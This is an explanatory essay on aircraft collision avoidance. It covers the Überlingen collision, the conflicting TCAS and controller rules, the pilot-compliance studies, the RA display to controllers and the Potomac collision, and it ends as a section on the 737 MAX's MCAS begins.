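EUROCONTROL describes what appears to be this event, without naming it. The 747 captain could see the DC-10 and kept descending, because the airline's procedures at the time ranked avoiding traffic by sight above an RA. The DC-10 crew followed their RA, so both aircraft were descending. At the last second the 747 captain made a violent manoeuvre to pass under the DC-10. The aircraft missed each other by a reported 10 metres, and about 100 people on the 747 were hurt.

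Judging by sight is harder than the airline's procedure implied. At high altitude, a pilot cannot easily tell how far away another aircraft is or whether it is higher or lower, and the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the RA.

The Japanese investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that writes international aviation rules, put more emphasis on following an RA when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Their report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision. As with Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, the same mistake had been made about a year and a half earlier with less serious results, and the lesson had not reached the people who needed it.

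### The control room in Zurich

Germany had delegated control of the airspace around Überlingen to Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. Two controllers were on the night shift for all of Zurich's airspace. At about 21:15 UTC (11:15 p.m. local time), one of them went to a lounge to rest and did not expect to return until the morning. The schedule did not provide for this, but controllers had done it for years and management knew about it.

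The remaining controller had to use two workstations, with radar screens set to different scales and separate radio frequencies, and had to move from one to the other to speak to different aircraft. Meanwhile technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors in the computer system. This affected the control room in several ways:

- The radar ran in a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert. BFU estimates that the alert would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller didn't know it was off.
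- The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off from 21:23 until less than a minute before the collision, and the backup telephone system had a fault.
- Because of the reduced radar mode, controllers had to keep aircraft at the same height at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5.

Then a delayed Airbus arrived for Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby, and the controller spent several of the last minutes before the collision trying to telephone the airport about it. At 21:33:24 a conflict alert went off at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe, where controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich without getting through. An audible alert sounded in Zurich at 21:35:00, but nobody noticed it. A manager assigned to support the controller was in the room, but nobody had told the controller about the manager's role.

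The BFU concluded that the radar was good enough for safe operation even in its reduced mode, and that one controller could in general have handled the three aircraft. But the second controller was in the lounge and the visual alert was off, so no person or system was in place to catch a mistake. The controller needed to order a descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but gave the order one minute later.

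### The last fifty seconds

The Russian aircraft was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154M carrying 69 people, and the other was a Boeing 757 with a crew of two, operated for the cargo company DHL. The BFU reconstructed the events from flight recorders, cockpit recordings, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory. |
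| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev is just starting down. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev crew confirms it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to the right. It is ahead to the left. |
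| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor in the right seat, who was in charge. The copilot, who sat behind them and had no duties on this flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend, and eight seconds before the collision he again mentioned the instruction to climb, but nobody acted on it.

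The crew had passed a TCAS course that included no simulator practice, and the airline said its pilots had never had an RA in service. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the pilots flew with it only on some trips abroad. The BFU assumes the crew would have obeyed the RA if the controller hadn't spoken first. By the time the RA came, the instructor had ordered a descent and the commander was pushing the control column forward, so following TCAS meant reversing that decision as well as disobeying the controller.

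On the Boeing, the copilot had just gone to the lavatory. The captain followed the RA alone and reached the required rate of descent within 12 seconds. The crew reported the descent to the controller 23 seconds after the RA, once the copilot was back and the frequency was free. The first part of the message was garbled, and during the second part the controller was at the other workstation, where a call from the Airbus came in at the same time.

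TCAS could have reversed its orders only if the aircraft it would then tell to climb had already been more than 100 feet above the other. The two descended at almost the same height, so TCAS never reversed its orders.

### What pilots had been told

BFU and Ladkin both collected the instructions that existed on RAs. The British one comes from Ladkin, who does not date it.

| Text | Instruction to pilots |
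|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air (Annex 2) | You remain responsible for whatever action best averts a collision, including manoeuvres based on an RA. |
| ICAO flight procedures (PANS-OPS) | TCAS is there to assist you. You keep your best judgement and full authority. |
| ICAO technical standards (Annex 10) | Avoid manoeuvring against an RA. |
| ICAO training guidance (1997) | If an RA conflicts with a controller's instruction, you should follow the RA. |
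| US Federal Aviation Administration circular (October 2001) | Follow the RA at once, unless that is unsafe or you have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority | You should follow the RA, but "should" leaves discretion for rare cases where this would make matters worse. |
| Tupolev 154M manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS is an additional one. Never manoeuvre against an RA. |

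The American circular came closest to a priority rule, and BFU considered it clear and unambiguous. It had no legal force for either aircraft, although the Boeing's operator based its training on it. The Tupolev crew's manual gave contradictory instructions for their situation, because it put the controller first but prohibited what the controller had told them to do. Elsewhere it listed the action after a resolution advisory as a recommendation to the crew. The manufacturer's guide, which the Russian training centre used, called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that TCAS matters only when there is no controller. Russia also had a right-of-way rule under which a pilot who sees another aircraft on the left at the same height descends. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, and although the rule did not apply in Germany, Ladkin suspects it was a habit.

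After the accident, ICAO, BFU and Ladkin drew different conclusions from the same sentence in Annex 2. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, an August 2002 letter to its member states, quoted it as proof that the rules recognised the importance of TCAS. BFU quoted it as proof that the rules did not make clear what a pilot has to do after an RA. Ladkin took it to mean that avoiding a collision comes first, even ahead of following an RA. All three readings fit the wording, which is a serious defect in a rule for pilots with 36 seconds to act. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* also reports BFU's concern that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the ICAO texts differently.

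The BFU objected most strongly to the phrase about best judgement and full authority, because it gave pilots a freedom that does not fit how TCAS works. The clearest warning against manoeuvring the wrong way was in Annex 10, a mostly technical specification that few pilots would have had reason to open.

### The new priority rule

In its letter of 30 August 2002, ICAO changed no rules but asked states to make sure that airlines' manuals stressed the importance of following an RA, even against a controller's instruction, and of never manoeuvring the opposite way. Airlines were to cover this in pilots' initial and recurrent training and test them on it in their regular proficiency checks. ICAO put the RA first because the controller may not know about it.

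On 1 October 2002, the BFU went further and recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey an RA unless doing so would be too dangerous, even if a contrary instruction comes before, during or after the RA.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the two parts of the new rules. The first was an amendment to Annex 6, the standards for operating aircraft. The ICAO Council adopted it in March 2003, and it became applicable on 27 November 2003. It requires every airline's operations manual to cover collision avoidance and the use of TCAS, including training. The second was a change to the flight procedures in PANS-OPS, which contains the priority rule. Under this rule, pilots must follow an RA immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre against it.

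The rule still allows some overrides. A pilot who gets a ground or stall warning must deal with that first. ICAO also kept the phrase about the pilot's best judgement and full authority, despite BFU's criticism, though in practice the new text makes it much harder to use that phrase to justify obeying a controller instead of the machine. Still unsatisfied, BFU asked ICAO again in May 2004 for uniform and unambiguous rules, and for audits of whether states apply them. Researchers have since measured how often pilots comply and found that compliance is far from perfect.

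### When the controller stops being responsible

Controllers are normally responsible for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Even before the Überlingen collision, ICAO's procedures for controllers suspended this responsibility during a resolution advisory (RA), because it is dangerous for pilots to receive two instructions at once.

The responsibility ended once an aircraft left its clearance (the route and height the controller had approved) to follow an RA. This applied to that aircraft and to any others that its manoeuvre directly affected. After a pilot reported such a manoeuvre, the controller could pass on information about other traffic but was not allowed to try to change that aircraft's path. The responsibility resumed in one of two ways:

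- The crew reported that they were back on their clearance, and the controller acknowledged this.
- The crew reported that they were returning to it, the controller acknowledged this and gave them a different clearance, and the crew acknowledged that.

At Überlingen the Boeing left its clearance a second or two after the resolution advisory (RA). Under these rules, the controller was then no longer responsible for keeping it away from the Tupolev. But the controller had no way of knowing this, and six seconds later repeated the order to the Tupolev crew. The Boeing crew made the first report of an RA at 21:35:19. The Tupolev crew never reported theirs, so the procedure did not prohibit the controller from giving them instructions.

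ICAO clarified the procedure in November 2007. The controller's responsibility now also ends when a pilot reports an RA, and the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict. Pilots just say "TCAS RA" and no longer have to describe the manoeuvre. This makes it clearer to both sides when responsibility shifts, but the controller still has to hear the message. The BFU had recommended sending RAs to controllers automatically, and some countries later tried this.

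### The case for obeying the controller

The best argument for following the controller is BFU's own finding that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Ladkin turns this into a formal proof that the use of TCAS was a necessary cause. Without an RA, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed underneath. Ladkin puts the gap at about 600 feet, but the height of the collision suggests about 1,100.

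The proof seems correct, but it doesn't show that pilots should obey controllers. The collision would also not have happened if the Tupolev crew had followed their RA. EUROCONTROL's simulations for BFU showed that the first pair of RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. A rule that pilots obey the controller also has to work when the controller is wrong, and RAs often come just after a controller's mistake. In Japan, the 747 captain obeyed an instruction meant for the other aircraft.

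Russia raised different concerns at an ICAO conference in 2003. The Russian Federation's *Controller/Pilot Interaction in Solving the Problem of Conflict Resolution* (2003) did not ask for controllers to have priority, but for more study before anyone settled how pilots and controllers should interact. It gave these reasons:

- Engineers had developed the systems on the ground and in the air largely independently of each other.
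- Near airports, controllers may bring aircraft almost as close together as the distance at which TCAS reacts, so contradictory orders are possible there even in normal work.
- A false RA can make a crew leave a safe path and create a conflict that did not exist before.

The last two points are reasonable, and EUROCONTROL's case of the ATR and the third aircraft shows that a manoeuvre for one conflict can cause another. But that happened because the 737 pilot had ignored an RA. EUROCONTROL's main reply to arguments for obeying the controller is that TCAS has better information about height. TCAS updates the other aircraft's height every second, in steps of 25 feet if that aircraft has a modern transponder, while a controller's radar typically updates every 4 to 10 seconds in steps of 100 feet. The height on the controller's screen can differ from the true height by 500 feet when an aircraft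 is climbing or descending.

Zurich's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds that night. At 21:35:13 the controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. The Boeing was already a few hundred feet lower, but its descent did not appear on the screen until 21:35:24. Even a controller watching closely would have had only eight seconds before the collision to notice that both aircraft were descending and act.

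Ladkin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is premature to force pilots to follow a method that may be wrong. Researchers had proved that the TCAS method works for two aircraft, but it deals with conflicts in pairs, and they knew that it fails for some larger groups. Ladkin describes a case with three aircraft that nobody had resolved. As an example, Ladkin considers a perfectly rational commander in the Tupolev. The controller had ordered a descent and reported traffic on the right, which neither the crew nor TCAS could detect. The commander might conclude that there was a third aircraft at or above their height, in which case it would make sense to descend towards the one they could see.

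This explains how a sensible crew might keep descending, but not why this crew started, because they had already decided to descend when the false report came, 17 seconds after the RA. Ladkin does not claim that they reasoned this way. Still, it is not unusual for a controller to mix up left and right, and a rule that relies on a crew ignoring what they have just heard will sometimes fail.

The disagreement is partly about how often such cases occur. Conflicts between three aircraft that TCAS can't solve are presumably rare, although neither side gives a figure, whereas pilots who went the wrong way in a conflict between two aircraft had already caused one collision and several near misses. BFU also argues that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS, since the crew usually can't see what the other aircraft is doing, let alone know what its crew has been told. Ladkin agrees that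 any two crews who meet should have the same understanding of the rules, which seems the most important point. Many crews had already learned to follow RAs, so putting the controller first would have meant retraining all of them. Until that was done, some crews would have followed their RAs and others the controller, which is the mixture that led to the deaths at Überlingen.

### Where the blame fell

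The BFU's task was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but governments still argued about its findings. It named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew went against the resolution advisory (RA). The underlying causes it cited were contradictory rules and a Skyguide management that tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

*Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the set of appendices to BFU's report, contains objections from three countries, none of which asked for more blame to be placed on its own side. Russia stressed the controller's false report. It also thought the Boeing crew could have avoided the collision, because they heard the controller order the Tupolev to descend. BFU thought the Boeing crew had reacted correctly. Switzerland wanted the causes to include the Tupolev's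 descent below the 35,000 feet the controller had assigned. But the aircraft collided only 110 feet below that height, so levelling off there would have left almost no margin.

Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted stronger criticism of Skyguide's management. This objection has the most support in the documents. Skyguide's own procedures permitted a single controller only if radar and communications were working properly and the visual conflict alert was on, and none of these conditions was met that night. According to FlightGlobal, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

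In February 2004, before the BFU published its report, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision stabbed the controller to death.

In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. It gave three of the managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the court held managers responsible for how the night shift and the maintenance were organised. But the case is a poor test of that idea because the controller had died, and nobody knows whether the court would have convicted the controller too.

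In the civil case, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to Bashkirian Airlines in July 2006 for the loss of the Tupolev. Air traffic control is a task of the state under German law, and the court found that Germany had never validly transferred it to Skyguide. The arrangement rested on letters of agreement between the German and Swiss air navigation services. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court had decided the legal question. The case shows that a state can be held liable for mistakes in a service it does not run if it hands over a safety task without settling who pays when something goes wrong.

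A Tokyo court acquitted both controllers, the trainee and the supervisor, in 2006, but an appeal court convicted them in 2008, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010. Both received suspended prison sentences. The aircraft would not have come so close if the 747 captain had followed the RA, but the Supreme Court found that his decision was largely a result of the mistaken instruction, so it did not break the link between the controllers' error and the injuries.

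That is a fair description of how the captain came to be descending. But the airline's procedure of trusting sight over an RA also contributed, as did the international rules that did not rule it out, and no one was convicted over either. The court was judging events from before the 2003 amendment. A pilot who disobeys an RA today breaks an explicit rule, so a controller in the same position would have a stronger argument that the pilot shares the blame.

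## Do pilots follow the collision-avoidance rule? Measurements and fixes since 2003

Since November 2003, pilots have had to follow an RA even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. In October 2020, EUROCONTROL published a large study that found pilots flew 38 percent of RAs correctly. After experts questioned how it had scored the pilots, EUROCONTROL added a second method, which put the share at 55 percent. Under both methods, pilots did worst on RAs to climb or descend, following about a third of them at most.

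### Two ways to score a pilot

When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of these reports from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It analysed the 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, because a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond.

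Their Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 and 12 seconds after the RA with what the RA required. It does not account for what the aircraft was doing when the RA came. Method B takes this into account and tests whether the pilot has changed the vertical speed as much as ICAO's standard pilot would have. The standard pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g.

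Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS issues an RA to level off. The standard pilot does nothing for five seconds, then reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet a minute each second. At 8 seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, and it levels off just after 9 seconds. Method B counts this RA as followed, but Method A counts it as flown the opposite way because the aircraft is still climbing.

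About two thirds of the RAs were orders to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that height. The pilot intends to stop in time, but TCAS has no information about that intention.

| Pilot's response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
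|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| RAs scored | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

The widely quoted 38 percent is the Method A result at 8 seconds, from the first edition of October 2020. FlightGlobal reported it at the time, along with a statement by the international associations of pilots and controllers that the trend "remains alarming". That winter, Drozdowski and Michalski added in a magazine article, *What's Going On Up There?*, that in about 40 percent of level-off RAs pilots had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it.

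Method B, which EUROCONTROL added in February 2021, contradicts this, with only one opposite response among 759 level-off RAs. Under Method A, 315 of the 348 opposite responses were to level-off RAs, so most of those pilots were probably still levelling off. Michalski and Drozdowski now think that Method A may overcount opposite responses, and that only data from the aircraft's own recorders can settle which method is better.

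The results for climb and descend RAs are worse, and the choice of method explains much less of the problem. Under Method B, pilots followed 31 percent of these 270 RAs at 8 seconds, responded too weakly to 39 percent, and made no change that the radar could detect in another 23 percent. The results were no better at 12 seconds.

The effect on safety is harder to show because few of the encounters were close. Among those where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile of each other, two pilots followed a climb RA and ended up more than 600 feet above or below the other aircraft. Seventeen did not respond to a climb RA, and their vertical separation averaged about 300 feet, with one passing within 24 feet vertically.

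Some crews could not have followed an RA because their TCAS would not have issued one. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was switched off, broken or missing on 1.4 percent. On another 0.6 percent, it was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. The study suggests this was mostly because the crew had selected the wrong mode. Airlines in Europe may usually fly an aircraft with a broken TCAS for up to ten days, but 14 aircraft reported the fault on all 14 days of the sample.

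### What pilots say about it

The radar study did not examine why pilots did not follow RAs, and it cannot distinguish a permitted override from a mistake. A pilot who ignores an RA because of a stall warning is following the rule, but on radar this looks the same as not paying attention.

The main source on why pilots don't follow RAs is a survey of 3,800 pilots in 95 countries, carried out at the end of 2016 by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that 37 percent of the pilots had experienced an RA in the previous five years, and that 15 percent of those who had experienced one had not followed it. A EUROCONTROL leaflet, also titled *TCAS RA Not Followed*, restated this as "15% of RAs not followed", which is a different claim, because a pilot may have had several RAs and ignored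 only one. Blajev and Drozdowski put the share of RAs not followed at about 11 percent.

The most common reason for not following an RA, given by 45 percent, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft and avoided it by sight, as the Japan Airlines captain did in 2001. Another 15 percent said the RA was very short, 11 percent said they were close to the ground, and only 5 percent said they did not trust TCAS. These percentages come from about 200 pilots, because most of the 3,800 either had not had an RA or had followed it.

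The survey finds 11 percent noncompliance and the radar study at least 45 percent, probably mainly because they count different things. A pilot who climbs at 1,000 feet a minute instead of 1,500 is likely to remember following the RA, but the radar study counts the response as too weak. Pilots may also have forgotten events from five years ago or preferred not to admit them. Under Method B, 10 percent of pilots did nothing or went the wrong way, which is close to the survey's estimate but partly by coincidence, because about a third of the pilots who admitted not following an RA had responded in the right direction but too weakly.

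The radar data also suggest that seeing the other aircraft does not fully explain poor responses to RAs. In the survey, almost half of the RAs that pilots did not or could not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, where pilots can usually see other traffic better. But the radar study found poor responses at all altitudes. Above 29,000 feet, 20 of 28 responses to climb RAs were too weak by Method A.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS RA Downlink Safety Summary Report* (2007) recommended finding out why crews did not always follow an RA when a controller contradicted it. Fifteen years later, Michalski and Drozdowski were still recommending separate research into the reasons. Until that research is done, regulators and airlines have to choose between remedies without knowing which problem is the largest.

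### Training, monitoring and clearer wording

The radar data contained one RA for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year can expect one about every eight years. Pilots therefore have to practice responding to RAs almost entirely in simulators, which the Tupolev crew at Überlingen had never done.

The survey suggests that surprise is important in this training. Of the pilots who had followed their RA, 46 percent had known beforehand that their training session would include one, compared with 58 percent of those who had not followed it precisely or had been unable to. Pilots in the second group were also less likely to have trained in the previous six months (64 percent against 75). EUROCONTROL concludes in its leaflet that regular, realistic training without advance warning makes pilots more likely to comply. That is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation,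 and airlines that surprise their crews in the simulator may be better run in other ways.

Airlines can also check what their pilots did on real flights. Many download data from the aircraft's recorders after each flight, and software can pick out every RA, including those the crew did not report. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends that an analyst then check whether the response was fast and strong enough. If it was not, a safety manager should go through an animation of the flight with both pilots, "in a positive spirit as a learning opportunity", and may send them for more simulator training. If the pilots have not filed a report, typically only a designated gatekeeper may contact them, to protect their identity.

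This is close to what Ryan and colleagues recommend, because pilots can report a mistake without expecting punishment. It also provides better data than radar. But airlines typically keep the results to themselves, so a regulator cannot combine them to see whether compliance is improving across the industry.

Another response was to change what TCAS announces. Version 7.0 had an RA worded "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which left out the direction, so pilots had to read it from an instrument. Version 7.1, which is compulsory in Europe, replaced this with "Level off, level off". Under Method B, pilots followed between 62 and 69 percent of level-off RAs, about twice the share for climb and descend RAs, and almost nobody went the wrong way. The new wording may have helped, but the study can't be used to compare it with the old phrase because every aircraft was assumed to have version 7.1 already.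 Level-off RAs are also easier to follow, since the pilot was usually about to level off anyway.

Many of these RAs are avoidable. To prevent them, ICAO recommends that pilots slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute or less for the last 1,000 feet before their assigned altitude if they know another aircraft is nearby. Fewer unnecessary RAs might also make pilots take the remaining ones more seriously, although none of these studies tested that.

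### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

On most aircraft, TCAS isn't connected to the autopilot, so a pilot who gets an RA has to switch the autopilot off and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies the RA. Blajev and Drozdowski considered this mode the only available measure that limits the harm when pilots don't follow an RA correctly. It should also reduce excessive responses, which can injure passengers or bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one.

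The radar study can't show how well the automatic mode works, because it did not separate aircraft with the mode from those without it. By Method B, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61 percent of RAs, compared with 54 percent for the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900, but the study found no clear difference between the two manufacturers overall.

IATA and EUROCONTROL tell pilots to watch the autopilot throughout the manoeuvre and take over if it does not hold the commanded vertical speed. Weyer would therefore be partly right to object that automatic flying only moves the pilot's decision somewhere else. But the new decision is much easier than the one the Tupolev crew faced, because the pilot compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the commanded one, both shown on an instrument, and doesn't have to work out whether TCAS or the controller is right.

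### Showing RAs to the controller

At Überlingen the controller repeated an order to descend because nobody had told him about the RAs. Pilots are still slow to report them. *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, cites 2009 studies which found that only half of RAs are reported within 16 seconds, and that pilots report fewer than half of climb and descend RAs at all. The aircraft already transmits each RA to the ground, so the controller's screen could display it automatically.

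EUROCONTROL tested this idea in two main experiments. In the first, RADE-1, in November 2003, 30 controllers from ten European centres watched replays of traffic as if they were supervising a trainee. The experiment compared four versions of the screen, one without RAs and three that displayed them in different ways (Dehn 2009, *RADE-1 Experimental Report*). The scenarios included pilot errors, controller errors and false alerts. Controllers who saw the RAs were better at remembering which ones TCAS had issued, but they did not understand the conflict any better, and eye tracking found no significant difference in where they looked. Most still wanted the display, provided it was for information only and gave them no new duties.

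Watching a replay is very different from controlling traffic, so in late 2005 EUROCONTROL had 12 controllers direct simulated flights in an experiment called RADE-2A. They completed 48 runs with an RA, half of them with the display. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) found that controllers gave two instructions that contradicted an RA, both in runs without the display. The display is meant to prevent this error, but two cases are weak evidence, because even if the display had no effect, both would fall in the runs without it about one time in four.

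Other results were mixed. With the display, controllers remembered more about RAs caused by a pilot's or controller's mistake. Aircraft came too close together as often with the display as without it. Controllers answered unrelated requests from pilots just as well with the display, despite a worry that they would concentrate on the RA and neglect other traffic.

The 2007 safety assessment concluded that the display would probably improve safety on balance, but could not calculate by how much. A later simulation in Langen, Germany, did not determine this either. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* reports that the simulation could not reproduce authentic RAs.

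One objection is that the message takes a few seconds to reach the screen, and in that time TCAS may have reversed the RA. A controller who then warns a third aircraft might describe the wrong manoeuvre. SKYbrary points out that all radar information has this problem, so the delay is a reason to use the display cautiously but not a strong argument against having it.

The legal objection is more serious. Suppose an RA appears on the controller's screen, but the pilot has not reported it and the aircraft has not left its clearance. Under ICAO's rule, the controller is still responsible for separating the aircraft and is expected to keep giving instructions, but knows that any instruction may contradict the RA. If the controller stays silent and the pilot ignores the RA, nobody is keeping the aircraft apart. The radar study suggests this could happen fairly often, since pilots made no detectable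 response to almost a quarter of climb and descend RAs.

It is unclear whether a court would hold the controller liable in such a case. The legal services of EUROCONTROL and DFS, the German air traffic control company, argue in their assessment, *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, that "responsible" in this ICAO rule has a legal meaning as well as an operational one. If they are right, a change to a controller's screen can also change who risks being sued. ICAO could remove much of the doubt by stating what a controller must do when an RA appears on the screen without a report from the pilot. As of April 2015, it had no provisions on displaying RAs to controllers.

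Some air traffic control providers have introduced the display anyway, helped by manufacturers that include it in their systems. These providers differ in how much detail they show and what they expect controllers to do with it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority asked the British provider not to use it. Practices therefore differ across some European borders.

### The Washington collision and the limits of TCAS near the ground

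On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blames failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army.

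The jet had a working TCAS, but it could not have issued an RA at about 300 feet, where the collision happened. TCAS does not issue RAs below about 1,000 feet, because a crew following an order to descend could hit the ground. The jet's crew got only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before impact. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it.

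The NTSB simulated what would have happened if the jet had been equipped with ADS-B In, which receives the satellite-derived positions that other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out. In the simulation, the jet's crew received alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. The first would have come almost 40 seconds earlier than the warning they actually received, and would have told them where the helicopter was. However, ADS-B In works best when the other aircraft is transmitting, and the helicopter's ADS-B Out was not working that night.

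The NTSB also looked at ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace TCAS. Instead of following fixed rules written by engineers, as TCAS does, ACAS X uses a large table of situations and best responses that a computer worked out in advance from a statistical model of air traffic. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, uses the same antennas, displays and types of RA as TCAS, so pilots should notice little change, although an RA may come when they do not expect it. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) found that ACAS Xa's alerts were better than those of TCAS in this accident and that it could issue RAs at lower altitudes. The NTSB made recommendations to the FAA and to RTCA, which writes American standards for such equipment.

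Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that a more advanced system would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, instead of the roughly one they had. He names ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, but the NTSB's comparison for the airliner used ACAS Xa, so it is unclear which equipment the estimate assumes. Eight seconds is also very little time, since ICAO's standard pilot would take five of them to react and would have climbed less than 100 feet by the end.

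Pilots would also receive these lower-altitude RAs in the phase of flight when they say they are most likely to disregard them. Blajev and Drozdowski give the example of a Fokker 100 passenger jet on final approach whose crew ignored RAs about a helicopter crossing its path. Pilots near an airport expect to see other aircraft close by, and breaking off a landing is a bigger step than levelling off early at 30,000 feet. If the FAA allows RAs at lower altitudes, airlines will have to train pilots specifically for this situation.

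The NTSB put ADS-B In at the top of its recommendations. The FAA has permanently closed the helicopter route that the Black Hawk was using. The NTSB criticised one bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, for not fully carrying out its recommendations. On 7 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a final agreement on another bill, the ROTOR Act, which Congress still has to vote on. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the ROTOR Act would require civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace to carry equipment that helps pilots locate nearby traffic, with an exception for high-security missions. Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) gives the deadline for ADS-B In as 2031, six years after the accident.

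## The Boeing 737 MAX: how regulators check what pilots are assumed to do

TCAS leaves the flying to pilots, although they often respond to an RA late or too weakly. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved part of the aircraft's tail by itself. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did so by mistake, the pilots would notice and respond within about four seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS activated by mistake on two flights, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

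Every aircraft manufacturer has to make assumptions about how pilots will react when equipment fails. These assumptions determine how dangerous a failure is rated, and therefore how reliable the equipment has to be. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. Every MAX had MCAS, although no law required it.

### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that these engines pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the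 nose down.

MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false high reading from that sensor could set it off. MCAS then moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop it for good, the crew had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

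In effect, the pilot had priority over MCAS for five seconds at a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, while the pilot's switches moved it by only 0.2. At these speeds, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would find that the stabiliser had moved about 1.1 degrees, and would need more than five seconds to move it back. MCAS would start again five seconds later, so the pilot would have to repeat the correction about every 14 seconds, or 25 times in six minutes, just to stay level.

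### Three flights with a faulty sensor

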